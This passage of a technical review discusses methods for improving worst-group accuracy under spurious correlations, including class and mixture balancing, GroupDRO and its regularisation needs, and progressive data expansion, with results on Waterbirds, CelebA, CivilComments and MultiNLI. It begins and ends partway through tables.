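| Waterbirds | 62 times | 19 times | 46% |
| CelebA | 52 times | 16 times | 30% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 12 times | 1.6 times | 23% |
| MultiNLI | 44 times | 44 times | 99.9% |

Class balancing nearly balances the groups in CivilComments, partly balances them in Waterbirds and CelebA, and changes nothing in MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size.

An experiment by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, shows how much these proportions matter. They trained networks with class-balanced sampling, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on half of the validation set, varying only how they drew the validation examples. The table gives the worst-group accuracies, along with the smallest group's share, calculated from the validation counts.

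| Dataset | Smallest group's share after class balancing | No balancing | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments | 19% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and group labels add nothing. Group labels add little on CivilComments, where class balancing leaves the groups almost equal in size. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the smallest group remains tiny after class balancing, and group labels add 13 and 6 points respectively.

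### Worst-group accuracy can collapse during training

Training the whole network on balanced classes is less reliable. In the same 2023 paper, class-balanced sampling raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA from 44.1% to 66.3%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, even though class balancing almost equalises the groups in that dataset. LaBonte and colleagues also saw worst-group accuracy on CivilComments decline during training, and could not explain why.

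In their 2024 paper, LaBonte and colleagues attribute the decline to the balancing method. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a pre-trained image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT Base, a pre-trained language model with 109 million parameters, on CivilComments. They used standard settings with a weak weight decay of 0.0001 and ran each experiment with three random seeds. To measure the full effect of overfitting, they trained without early stopping until the loss was about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two datasets. This took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA.

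On CelebA and CivilComments, class-balanced sampling and class upweighting both suffered what the paper calls a "catastrophic collapse", in which worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. Class subsampling preserved worst-group accuracy much better and gave the best result on CelebA, 74.1%. On Waterbirds, sampling and upweighting did not collapse, and subsampling had by far the lowest worst-group accuracy. The patterns on CelebA and Waterbirds were the same with ResNets and with Swin Transformers, another family of image networks.

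LaBonte and colleagues believe that the collapse comes from overfitting to the small group within the smaller class. Over 20 epochs on CelebA, class-balanced sampling shows the network each blond person's photograph about 67 times and each other photograph about 12 times. A blond man's photograph appears no more often than a blond woman's, but there are only 1,387 blond men, so the network can memorise their photographs without learning what they have in common. The paper does not test this explanation directly. The collapse also fits the theory that weights lose their effect once a large model fits all its training data.

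In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later balanced the groups instead of the classes, using a ResNet-50 and BERT Base. Balanced sampling and upweighting again collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and upweighting also collapsed on MultiNLI, so group labels do not prevent the collapse.

Hill and colleagues took the CelebA network that class upweighting had left with a very low worst-group accuracy and retrained only its last layer on class-balanced held-out data. Its worst-group accuracy rose to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's, so the earlier layers must still have contained usable information about hair colour. Repeated examples also seem to do little harm when only the last layer is trained. In the 2023 experiments on held-out CelebA data, class-balanced sampling, which repeats examples,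 gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.7%, and class subsampling gave 74.6%.

The loss of distinct images is a more likely cause of subsampling's poor result on Waterbirds than the shrinking share of landbirds on water, which LaBonte and colleagues blame. Class-balanced sampling reduces that share just as much, to 2.5% of draws, without the same harm. It keeps all 184 images of landbirds on water, while subsampling keeps about 56.

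### Mixture balancing

Subsampling loses variety in the larger class, and balanced sampling repeats the smaller class too often. LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise, mixture balancing, which has two steps.

1. Remove random examples from the larger class until it is $r$ times as big as the smaller one, where $r$ is below the original ratio.
2. Train on what remains, drawing mini-batches so that the classes appear equally often in expectation.

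Setting $r$ to 1 gives plain subsampling, and setting it to the original ratio gives balanced sampling. With $r = 2$ on Waterbirds, 2,226 landbirds remain, about 111 of them on water, and training draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird instead of 3.3 times as often. With $r = 3$ on CivilComments, 38% of the non-toxic comments remain, and training draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one instead of 7.8 times as often. Changing $r$ affects how many different examples training uses and how often they repeat, but not the expected share of each group in a mini-batch.

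Mixture balancing achieved its best worst-group accuracy at a 2:1 ratio on Waterbirds (81.1%) and a 3:1 ratio on CivilComments (77.6%). Both results beat subsampling, balanced sampling and upweighting, though balanced sampling was close behind on Waterbirds at 79.9%. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse, but plain subsampling remained best at 74.1%.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and drawing the classes in an intermediate proportion, such as 2:1. This did worse than the method with the removal step, because it corrects only part of the class imbalance.

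Someone without group labels also has to choose $r$ without them. LaBonte and colleagues compared three selection criteria on the validation set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, gave the same method and ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Selecting by a score from Tsirigotis and colleagues (2023), which also needs no group labels, gave the same choice on two datasets. On Waterbirds it gave balanced sampling, which was 1.2 points worse.

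This is encouraging, but Waterbirds is the easier test. Its validation set has evenly split backgrounds, so worst-class accuracy gives the rare groups far more influence than it would on data that resembled the training set. The CelebA result is stronger evidence because only 6% of the blond people in its validation set are men. In both cases, the criterion was used to choose only a balancing method and a ratio, with the other settings fixed.

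### Why two studies give opposite advice

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about class balancing. Class-balanced sampling had a worst-group accuracy of 82.9% on CelebA and 67.5% on CivilComments, compared with 79.7% and 61.3% for ERM. Class subsampling matched ERM on CelebA, but scored 82.4% on Waterbirds, three points below ERM, and only 51.2% on CivilComments. They advise against class subsampling, and suggest that randomly removing examples can discard the few from the worst group.

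That reason makes sense for Waterbirds but not for CivilComments. Class subsampling keeps every toxic comment and, on average, about 11,600 of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity. It is not clear why the result was so low.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned each method's settings and stopping point extensively, using validation group labels. When they chose these by average validation accuracy instead, class-balanced sampling lost 13.1 points of worst-group accuracy over the four datasets, and class subsampling lost 24.4. Class-balanced sampling was also sensitive to its settings, and its five best combinations on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%.

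Early stopping explains only part of this. The best class-balanced sampling model on CelebA trained for about 19 epochs, almost as many as the 20 in the later study, but it used a weight decay 100 times as strong and a different optimiser. Regularisation may therefore have done more than a shorter run to prevent the collapse on CelebA.

Chance also affects the rankings. On MultiNLI, class subsampling removes only 309 of 206,175 examples, so it is practically the same as ERM, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured 64.9% for subsampling and 67.6% for ERM. Each method had its own random search, and the gap of almost three points could come from the settings each search happened to try. The three-point deficit on Waterbirds could have the same cause, although LaBonte and colleagues also found that subsampling hurts there. The ten-point deficit on CivilComments is too large to explain this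 way.

When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues restricted early stopping and weight decay, class subsampling lost 8.5 points on average and class-balanced sampling lost 6.5. This conflicts with the results of LaBonte and colleagues, which suggest that balanced sampling should lose more than subsampling, at least on CelebA and CivilComments. The published averages combine the datasets, so they cannot resolve this conflict.

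With a group-labelled validation set, class-balanced sampling with careful tuning is a reasonable choice. Without one, long training with class-balanced sampling is risky, and mixture balancing with worst-class accuracy as the criterion has better support. LaBonte and colleagues recommend caution with class subsampling if the larger class contains a small group, but this advice is hard to follow when the groups are unknown.

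### Larger models

Class balancing also changes the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size had little effect on worst-group accuracy or reduced it, most severely on CivilComments.

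*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a Georgia Tech master's thesis that combines the 2024 and 2025 papers, reports that with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. On CivilComments, going from BERT Small to BERT Base added up to 12 points. Without class balancing, larger models could lose more than 10 points. Zhang also lists as a contribution that mixture balancing beats the other methods wherever they collapse, but the thesis's CelebA results contradict this.

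Increasing model size sometimes kept helping after models were large enough to fit all their training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising well beyond that size, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. The largest gain, up to 40 points, was on MultiNLI, where even BERT Base did not fit every example. That gain did not come from class balancing, and some of it is probably because very small language models do poorly on this task in general.

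These results seem to conflict with those of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, who found that larger networks did worse under group upweighting, but in their study, too, subsampling reversed the trend. The type of network also matters. LaBonte and colleagues repeated a study of pre-trained ResNets by Pham and colleagues (2021), this time balancing the classes. Balancing greatly increased the benefit of larger ResNets on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every network size but did not change the trend with size.

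### Differences that remain after balancing

Even with balanced classes, a network represents large and small groups differently. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread in the layer before the output. For a group with $n_g$ examples, feature vectors $z_i$ and mean $\bar z_g$, they computed the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}(z_i - \bar z_g)(z_i - \bar z_g)^\top.$$

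The largest eigenvalue of a group's feature covariance matrix is the variance in the direction where the group's features vary most. In networks trained with the best class-balancing method for each dataset, this eigenvalue was at least as large for the smaller group in a class as for the larger one. The only exception was one run for the non-blond class in CelebA, whose two groups are almost the same size. There was no such consistent pattern between groups from different classes.

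In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the largest imbalance in spread also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. Zhang suggests that widely spread features are harder for a single linear classifier to separate correctly. The evidence so far is correlational, and neither paper tests whether equalising the spread would raise worst-group accuracy.

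## What does minimising the worst group's loss add?

Reweighting and subsampling by group set each group's influence on training according to its size. GroupDRO uses each group's current loss instead, so training concentrates on the groups where the model does worst. These are not always the smallest groups, since a large group can be harder to learn than a small one.

### One objective, two forms

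With $L_g(\theta)$ again standing for the average training loss in group $g$, GroupDRO looks for the parameters

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues rewrite this with mixture weights $q_g$, which are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_q\; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on the worst group reaches that limit. If four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, equal weights give 0.675. The largest possible weighted average is 1.5, which requires giving the third group a weight of 1.

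The second form also explains the word "distributionally" in the method's name. If a model's expected loss on its worst group is 1.5, its expected loss on any mixture of the groups is at most 1.5. This guarantee does not cover changes in the distribution within a group.

### How the weights move

The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. With mini-batches, one step goes as follows.

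1. Draw a batch in which every group is equally likely to appear, and compute each group's average loss $L_g$.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta_q L_g}$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights move.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

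The table shows three updates with invented losses for the Waterbirds groups. All weights start at 0.25. The step size is 1 to make the changes easy to see, whereas Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1.

| Group | Loss 1 | Weight after | Loss 2 | Weight after | Loss 3 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.3 | 0.055 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.243 | 0.8 | 0.259 | 0.9 | 0.370 |
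| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 0.489 | 0.9 | 0.576 | 0.4 | 0.500 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

In the first update, the four exponentials are 1.105, 2.226, 4.482 and 1.350, which add up to 9.162. Waterbirds on land therefore get a weight of 4.482/9.162, or 0.489. Their loss then falls to 0.9 but is still the highest, so their weight rises again. By the third update, landbirds on water have the highest loss, so their weight rises and the total weight on the other groups falls.

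Waterbirds on land still have the largest weight after the third update, although their loss is now only 0.4. This is because the weights accumulate. Starting from equal weights, after $t$ updates

$$q_g^{(t)} \propto \exp\Big(\eta_q \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g^{(s)}\Big),$$

so a group's weight depends on its total past loss. The ratio between two groups' weights stops changing only when their losses are equal. Training therefore tends to equalise the losses of the hardest groups, while groups whose losses stay lower gradually lose their weight.

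An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues (2019) picked the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, and they prove that their gradual version converges if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one). The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental. An epoch of GroupDRO takes less than 5% longer than one of ordinary training.

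### Could fixed weights do the same?

Upweighting by group size amounts to keeping every $q_g$ at $1/|G|$ throughout training. GroupDRO can start from the same objective, but it changes the weights when the groups' losses differ. Could better fixed weights produce the same model?

For convex losses they can, under mild technical conditions. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a weaker result that also covers neural networks. Suppose there are finitely many groups, their losses are differentiable, and $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the worst-group loss. Then there are fixed weights $\lambda_g$, non-negative and adding up to one, for which

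$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla L_g(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If no weighted average of the group gradients were zero at $\theta^*$, there would be a direction in which every group's loss fell. A small step in that direction would lower the highest loss, so $\theta^*$ could not be a local minimum.

But a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $w$ and two groups, whose losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that keeps the minimum finite. At $w = 0$ both losses are 0.76, the lowest value the larger one can take, but this point is a local maximum of the equally weighted average. At $w = -3$ the average is close to zero, because one group's loss has fallen to −0.96 while the other's has risen to almost 1. Minimising an average can lower one group's loss by raising another's, and in this example no fixed weights lead to $w = 0$,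 where the two losses are equal.

Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in overparameterised networks, but say this needs more evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), they add that GroupDRO's usual algorithm would not find these solutions even if they existed, because each of its steps also descends a weighted average of the group losses. They conclude that, in practice, running the algorithm amounts to training on a well-chosen mixture of the groups.

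GroupDRO is still useful because the theorem does not provide the weights. They depend on the solution, and Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding them means solving a problem equivalent to the original one. GroupDRO searches for them during training instead of fixing them beforehand with a guess based on group size.

### When one group dominates

The converse result concerns what the weights imply. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum for some fixed weights, it is also a local minimum of

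$$\max_g \big(L_g(\theta) - r_g\big), \qquad r_g = L_g(\theta^*).$$

The calibration constants $r_g$ set how much loss to tolerate in each group. Plain GroupDRO makes them all equal, which can be a bad choice if one group is inherently harder, for example because its photographs come from a poor camera. That group's loss stays high with any model, so it gets nearly all the weight, and the other groups can lose a lot of accuracy for a small gain in the hard one.

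Even without such a group, equalising losses can reduce accuracy on the majority. In a small example with a linear classifier, Słowik and Bottou raised accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82%, while accuracy on the majority fell from 97% to 83%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on the symmetric version of the Squares dataset, where GroupDRO raised minority accuracy from almost zero to about 50% but reduced accuracy on the majority groups.

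Słowik and Bottou recommend estimating the lowest loss the model can reach on each group when trained for that group alone, and using these values as the $r_g$. GroupDRO then minimises the largest gap between a group's loss and its $r_g$. If a group's $r_g$ is itself unacceptably high, they advise improving the data or the model first, because GroupDRO cannot do better on a group than training for that group alone.

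### Why it needs regularisation

If a network fits every training example, every group's loss is close to zero, so GroupDRO has little left to trade off between groups. Zhai and colleagues' proof applies in this case, and shows that changing the example weights during training still leads to ERM's solution. *Contextures* (2025) extends the proof for linear models to momentum and Adam, two common variants of gradient descent, provided the training loss still goes to zero.

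Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation by training pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI, under three regimes.

- Standard training used the usual weight decay of 0.0001 for the image networks and none for BERT. It ran for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.
- Strong weight decay raised the penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.
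- Early stopping kept the standard settings but ended training after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training and test sets.

| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | GroupDRO, training | GroupDRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
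| | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, ERM and GroupDRO both fit the worst group almost perfectly but do much worse on new examples from it. Regularisation prevents the network from fitting every training example. ERM then leaves many of the errors in the small groups, where they add little to the average loss, and its worst-group accuracy on the image datasets falls even further. GroupDRO keeps the worst group's training accuracy high, and much more of that accuracy carries over to the test set because the regularised network memorises less.

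The Waterbirds result under standard training does not quite fit this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly when they fit all the data, but GroupDRO was 17 points ahead here. The weights may have influenced which features the network learned early on.

The researchers tried seven weight decay strengths from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and none beat training BERT without weight decay, so the improvement there came from early stopping. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues confirm that GroupDRO depends on regularisation. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points across the four benchmarks, nearly as much as the 12 points that balanced sampling lost.

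### An adjustment for small groups

Even a regularised network generalises less well from a small group than from a large one. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land, but by only 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Equal training losses therefore do not produce equal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that is larger for smaller groups:

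$$\min_\theta\; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

They choose the constant $C$ by worst-group validation accuracy. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group and 0.03 to that of the largest. For the two adjusted losses to be equal, the smallest group's training loss must be about 0.23 lower than the largest group's. In Słowik and Bottou's terms, the adjustment is a negative calibration constant. It makes the method depend on group size again, to correct for overfitting.

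The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the train-test gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Setting $C$ to 4 on Waterbirds overcompensated, improving performance on the small groups but reducing it on the large ones.

GroupDRO can also work with imperfect group labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. This produced 64 groups instead of four. GroupDRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Other methods infer groups from the data and run GroupDRO on those.

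### How much comes from the moving weights?

The often-quoted gains of 10 to 40 points are over ERM. Sagawa and colleagues also included balanced sampling in their final comparison, where they chose each method's weight decay and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced sampling | GroupDRO | Gain over ERM | Gain over balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
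| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 27.7 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 41.1 | 5.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 11.3 | 12.9 |

On the image datasets, balancing alone achieved most of the gain. GroupDRO's remaining lead is less certain. Each method's accuracy has a sampling error of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 to 2.8 on CelebA. If these errors are independent, the lead is about 2 standard errors on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA, so chance could explain part of it. The lead may also partly reflect extra tuning, because the researchers tried five non-zero values of $C$ for GroupDRO as well as the three weight decays they tried for every method. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ERM.

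Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that MultiNLI is an exception. GroupDRO reached 78.0% on it, compared with 69.6% for group-balanced sampling, the best of the balancing methods. On the other three benchmarks, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods that use group labels. GroupDRO and group-balanced sampling both average 81.3% on those three, and group subsampling averages 82.2%. GroupDRO's lead in their overall average therefore comes entirely from MultiNLI.

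They conjecture that balancing is too drastic for a mild spurious correlation. Only 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Group balancing removes the correlation completely, but subsampling does so by discarding almost all the data. Balanced sampling raises the share of pairs with negation to half of all draws, and its best run stopped after only two epochs. They think this loss of useful training cancels out the benefit of removing the correlation. GroupDRO, by contrast, can give a group only as much extra weight as the group's loss requires.

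Balancing and GroupDRO could treat the group of contradictions with negation differently. The group is fairly small, so balancing gives each of its examples about three times the normal weight, even though the negation word already points to the correct label. GroupDRO would lower the group's weight if its loss were low.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues illustrate it with a single sentence pair, which they call cherry-picked and which only GroupDRO classified correctly. They did not vary the strength of the correlation while holding the rest of the dataset fixed. CivilComments also has a fairly weak correlation, but GroupDRO scored 69.9% there and balanced sampling scored 72.0%. This suggests that a weak correlation is not enough to give GroupDRO an advantage, but it does not refute the conjecture, because 40% of the comments mention an identity and the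 spurious feature is therefore far from rare.

### Why it needs a small learning rate

Deng and colleagues argue that GroupDRO also needs a small learning rate, because its batches are balanced. In one epoch of 4,795 balanced draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land appears about 21 times, while about 71% of the landbirds on land do not appear at all. With a high learning rate, the network quickly fits the small groups. Most of the later gradient comes from images of the large groups that it has not yet seen, and these push it towards relying on the background. A small learning rate lets the network see varied examples from the large groups before it finishes learning the small ones.

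In their test on Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 1. With both set to 0.01, it needed fewer epochs but reached only 77.3%. Because both settings changed, the drop could come from the weaker weight decay. The 77.3% is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues measured under standard regularisation.

Learning rate and weight decay are also hard to separate in practice. Sagawa and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. Under standard weight decay this was 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA, but under strong weight decay it fell to 0.00001. Some of the need for slow training may therefore come from the strong weight decay.

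The best learning rates in the search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give Deng and colleagues some support. Group-balanced sampling, which also repeats small groups, did best on all four datasets at 0.00001, the lowest rate they tried. Group subsampling, which does not repeat them, did best at 0.0001 on all four. GroupDRO did best at 0.00001 on Waterbirds and CelebA and at 0.0001 on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, however, its best rate was 0.001, the highest they tried, so a very small learning rate is not always necessary.

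## How does progressive data expansion work?

Balanced sampling and GroupDRO repeat the few minority examples many times before the network has trained on most of the majority examples. Progressive data expansion (PDE) avoids this by starting with a small subset with equal-sized groups and adding other data later. Deng and colleagues derived it from a theory of how a small network learns when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature.

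### A model with two competing features

In the theory, each example has a label $y$ and a spurious label $a$, each of which is +1 or −1. The two labels agree in a fraction α > 1/2 of the training data. For Waterbirds, $y$ would be the type of bird, $a$ the background, and α 0.95.

An input consists of several vectors, called patches, in random order. One patch, $\beta_c\, y\, v_c$, carries the core feature, another, $\beta_s\, a\, v_s$, carries the spurious feature, and the rest are random noise. Here $v_c$ and $v_s$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set how strong each feature is. Deng and colleagues assume that the spurious feature is much stronger than the core feature.

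The network has one layer of filters $w_j$. It multiplies each filter with each patch, cubes the results and adds them up:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \sum_p \langle w_j, x^{(p)} \rangle^3.$$

The network predicts +1 when its output is positive and −1 when it is negative. The position of a patch does not affect the sum, so the network can detect a feature wherever it appears, which a linear model cannot do.

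Write $c_j = \langle w_j, v_c\rangle$ for how strongly filter $j$ responds to the core feature, and $s_j = \langle w_j, v_s\rangle$ for the spurious one. With $N$ examples and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j + \frac{3\eta\beta_c^3}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{all}} \ell_i\Big)\, c_j^2, \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + \frac{3\eta\beta_s^3}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{majority}} \ell_i - \sum_{\text{minority}} \ell_i\Big)\, s_j^2.$$

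Here $\ell_i$ is the slope of the loss, not the loss itself, and lies between 0 and 1. It is about one half at the start, when the network's output favors neither label, and close to zero once the network confidently classifies example $i$ correctly. The majority consists of the examples whose two labels agree.

The squares mean that a filter learns a feature faster the more it already responds to it. The minus sign appears because the spurious feature points to the wrong label in the minority. Early in training all the $\ell_i$ are about equal, so the growth of the core feature is proportional to $\beta_c^3$ and that of the spurious feature to $\beta_s^3(2\alpha - 1)$. The spurious feature therefore grows faster if

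$$\beta_s^3(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c^3.$$

Fazla and Hashemi's condition for very wide networks has the same form without the cubes, which come from the cubing in this network.

### How the spurious feature gets ahead

Both features follow the rule $x \leftarrow x + \eta A x^2$ and differ only in the coefficient $A$. Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 1 and both features start at 0.1. With $\alpha$ = 0.95 and $\beta_s$ = 1, the spurious feature has $A$ = 0.9. With $\beta_c$ = 0.5, the core feature has $A$ = 0.125.

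If we treat the steps as continuous time, the solution is

$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - A x_0 t},$$

which goes to infinity at $t = 1/(A x_0)$. The spurious feature gets there near step 11, when the core feature has reached only 0.116. On its own, the core feature would need 80 steps. Separate steps are slightly slower than the continuous approximation, but the pattern is the same.

| Step | Spurious feature | Core feature |
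|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.447 | 0.114 |
| 13 | 1.842 | 0.119 |

The $\ell_i$ shrink as a real network fits the majority, so the network does not diverge. But the time to divergence gives a simple rule that the feature with the larger product $A x_0$ dominates.

Theorem 2.2 by Deng and colleagues makes this precise for gradient descent from small random weights of typical size $\sigma_0$. After $1/(\eta\beta_s^3\sigma_0)$ steps, up to constants and logarithms, at least one filter responds strongly to the spurious feature, while every filter's response to the core feature has barely changed from its small initial value. The network then predicts $a$, so it gets the majority right and the minority wrong. The proof treats the core feature's coefficient as vanishingly small compared with the spurious one's, so the inequality above is only a rough guide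 to when this happens.

A test of the theory used 10,000 synthetic examples with α = 0.98, $\beta_c$ = 0.2 and $\beta_s$ = 1. ERM trained to convergence had an average accuracy of 97.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Adding momentum made no difference. With the two feature strengths swapped and the imbalance unchanged, ERM learned the core feature, so imbalance alone is not enough to cause the failure in this model.

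### After the early phase

The theorem covers only the period when the spurious feature becomes dominant. In the update rule above, the spurious feature stops growing once the minority's total $\ell_i$ equals the majority's. If the majority makes up 95% of the data, this happens when its average $\ell_i$ has fallen to 1/19 of the minority's. From then on, the minority examples have real influence on training, and the network can either learn the core feature or memorise those examples.

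Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed training for longer. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s, with one logical function of the string as the core feature and a simpler one as the spurious feature. A simpler or more strongly correlated spurious feature slowed learning of the core feature but did not prevent it, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. The networks used separate sets of neurons for the two features, and the neurons for the spurious feature remained after the core feature was fully learned. These experiments used fresh examples at every step, so the networks could not memorise a fixed set of minority examples. When data was limited, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

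In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a newer theorem for a more common kind of network, a two-layer ReLU network trained on mini-batches of fresh data. The core feature is whether two entries of the input differ, and the spurious feature is a single entry. The network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast, which then suppresses the core feature. If the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, minority accuracy goes to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature on its own. If the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature, again without forgetting the spurious one.

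Both results support the idea behind PDE in one respect, because if networks keep a spurious feature once they learn it, preventing them from learning it early should be easier than removing it later.

### Why a balanced subset helps

In a balanced subset, the majority and the minority are the same size, so the two sums in the update for $s_j$ cancel at the start and the spurious feature does not grow. The core feature still grows, because every example contributes to it with the same sign.

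Deng and colleagues state this as a lemma about the beginning of training, when the $\ell_i$ are all about equal. The update rule also suggests that, in this model, a balanced subset by itself corrects slight reliance on the spurious feature later in training. Such reliance makes the network do better on the majority, so the majority's $\ell_i$ fall below the minority's. The difference then becomes negative and pushes $s_j$ back down.

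### The algorithm

The steps below use the settings for Waterbirds.

1. Subsample the training data by group, which leaves 224 images, 56 from each group.
2. Train on this subset for 140 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01. This is the warm-up stage.
3. Lower the learning rate to 0.0001, but keep the weights and the optimiser's momentum.
4. Add 10 new images, drawing a similar number from each group that still has any left, and train for 10 epochs on the enlarged set. Repeat this step. This is the expansion stage.
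5. Return the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

An epoch here is one pass over the current set, so it is much shorter than a pass over all 4,795 images. The warm-up set already contains all of the smallest group, waterbirds on land, so the added images come from the other three groups. If the run continued long enough, it would also use up the landbirds on water, and every image added after that would show a bird on its usual background.

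On CelebA, PDE warms up for 16 epochs on 5,548 photographs, then adds 50 more every 10 epochs. On CivilComments, it warms up for 15 epochs on 13,705 comments, then adds 300 more every two epochs.

The CivilComments warm-up set is only roughly balanced, so the lemma about exact cancellation does not apply to it. A comment can mention any combination of eight identities and belong to either of two classes, which makes 512 possible groups. Many are empty or tiny, so cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave almost no data. Deng and colleagues instead take at most 150 comments from each group.

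### What each stage contributes

Deng and colleagues measured accuracy after each stage.

| Dataset | Worst group, after warm-up | Worst group, after expansion | Average, after warm-up | Average, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
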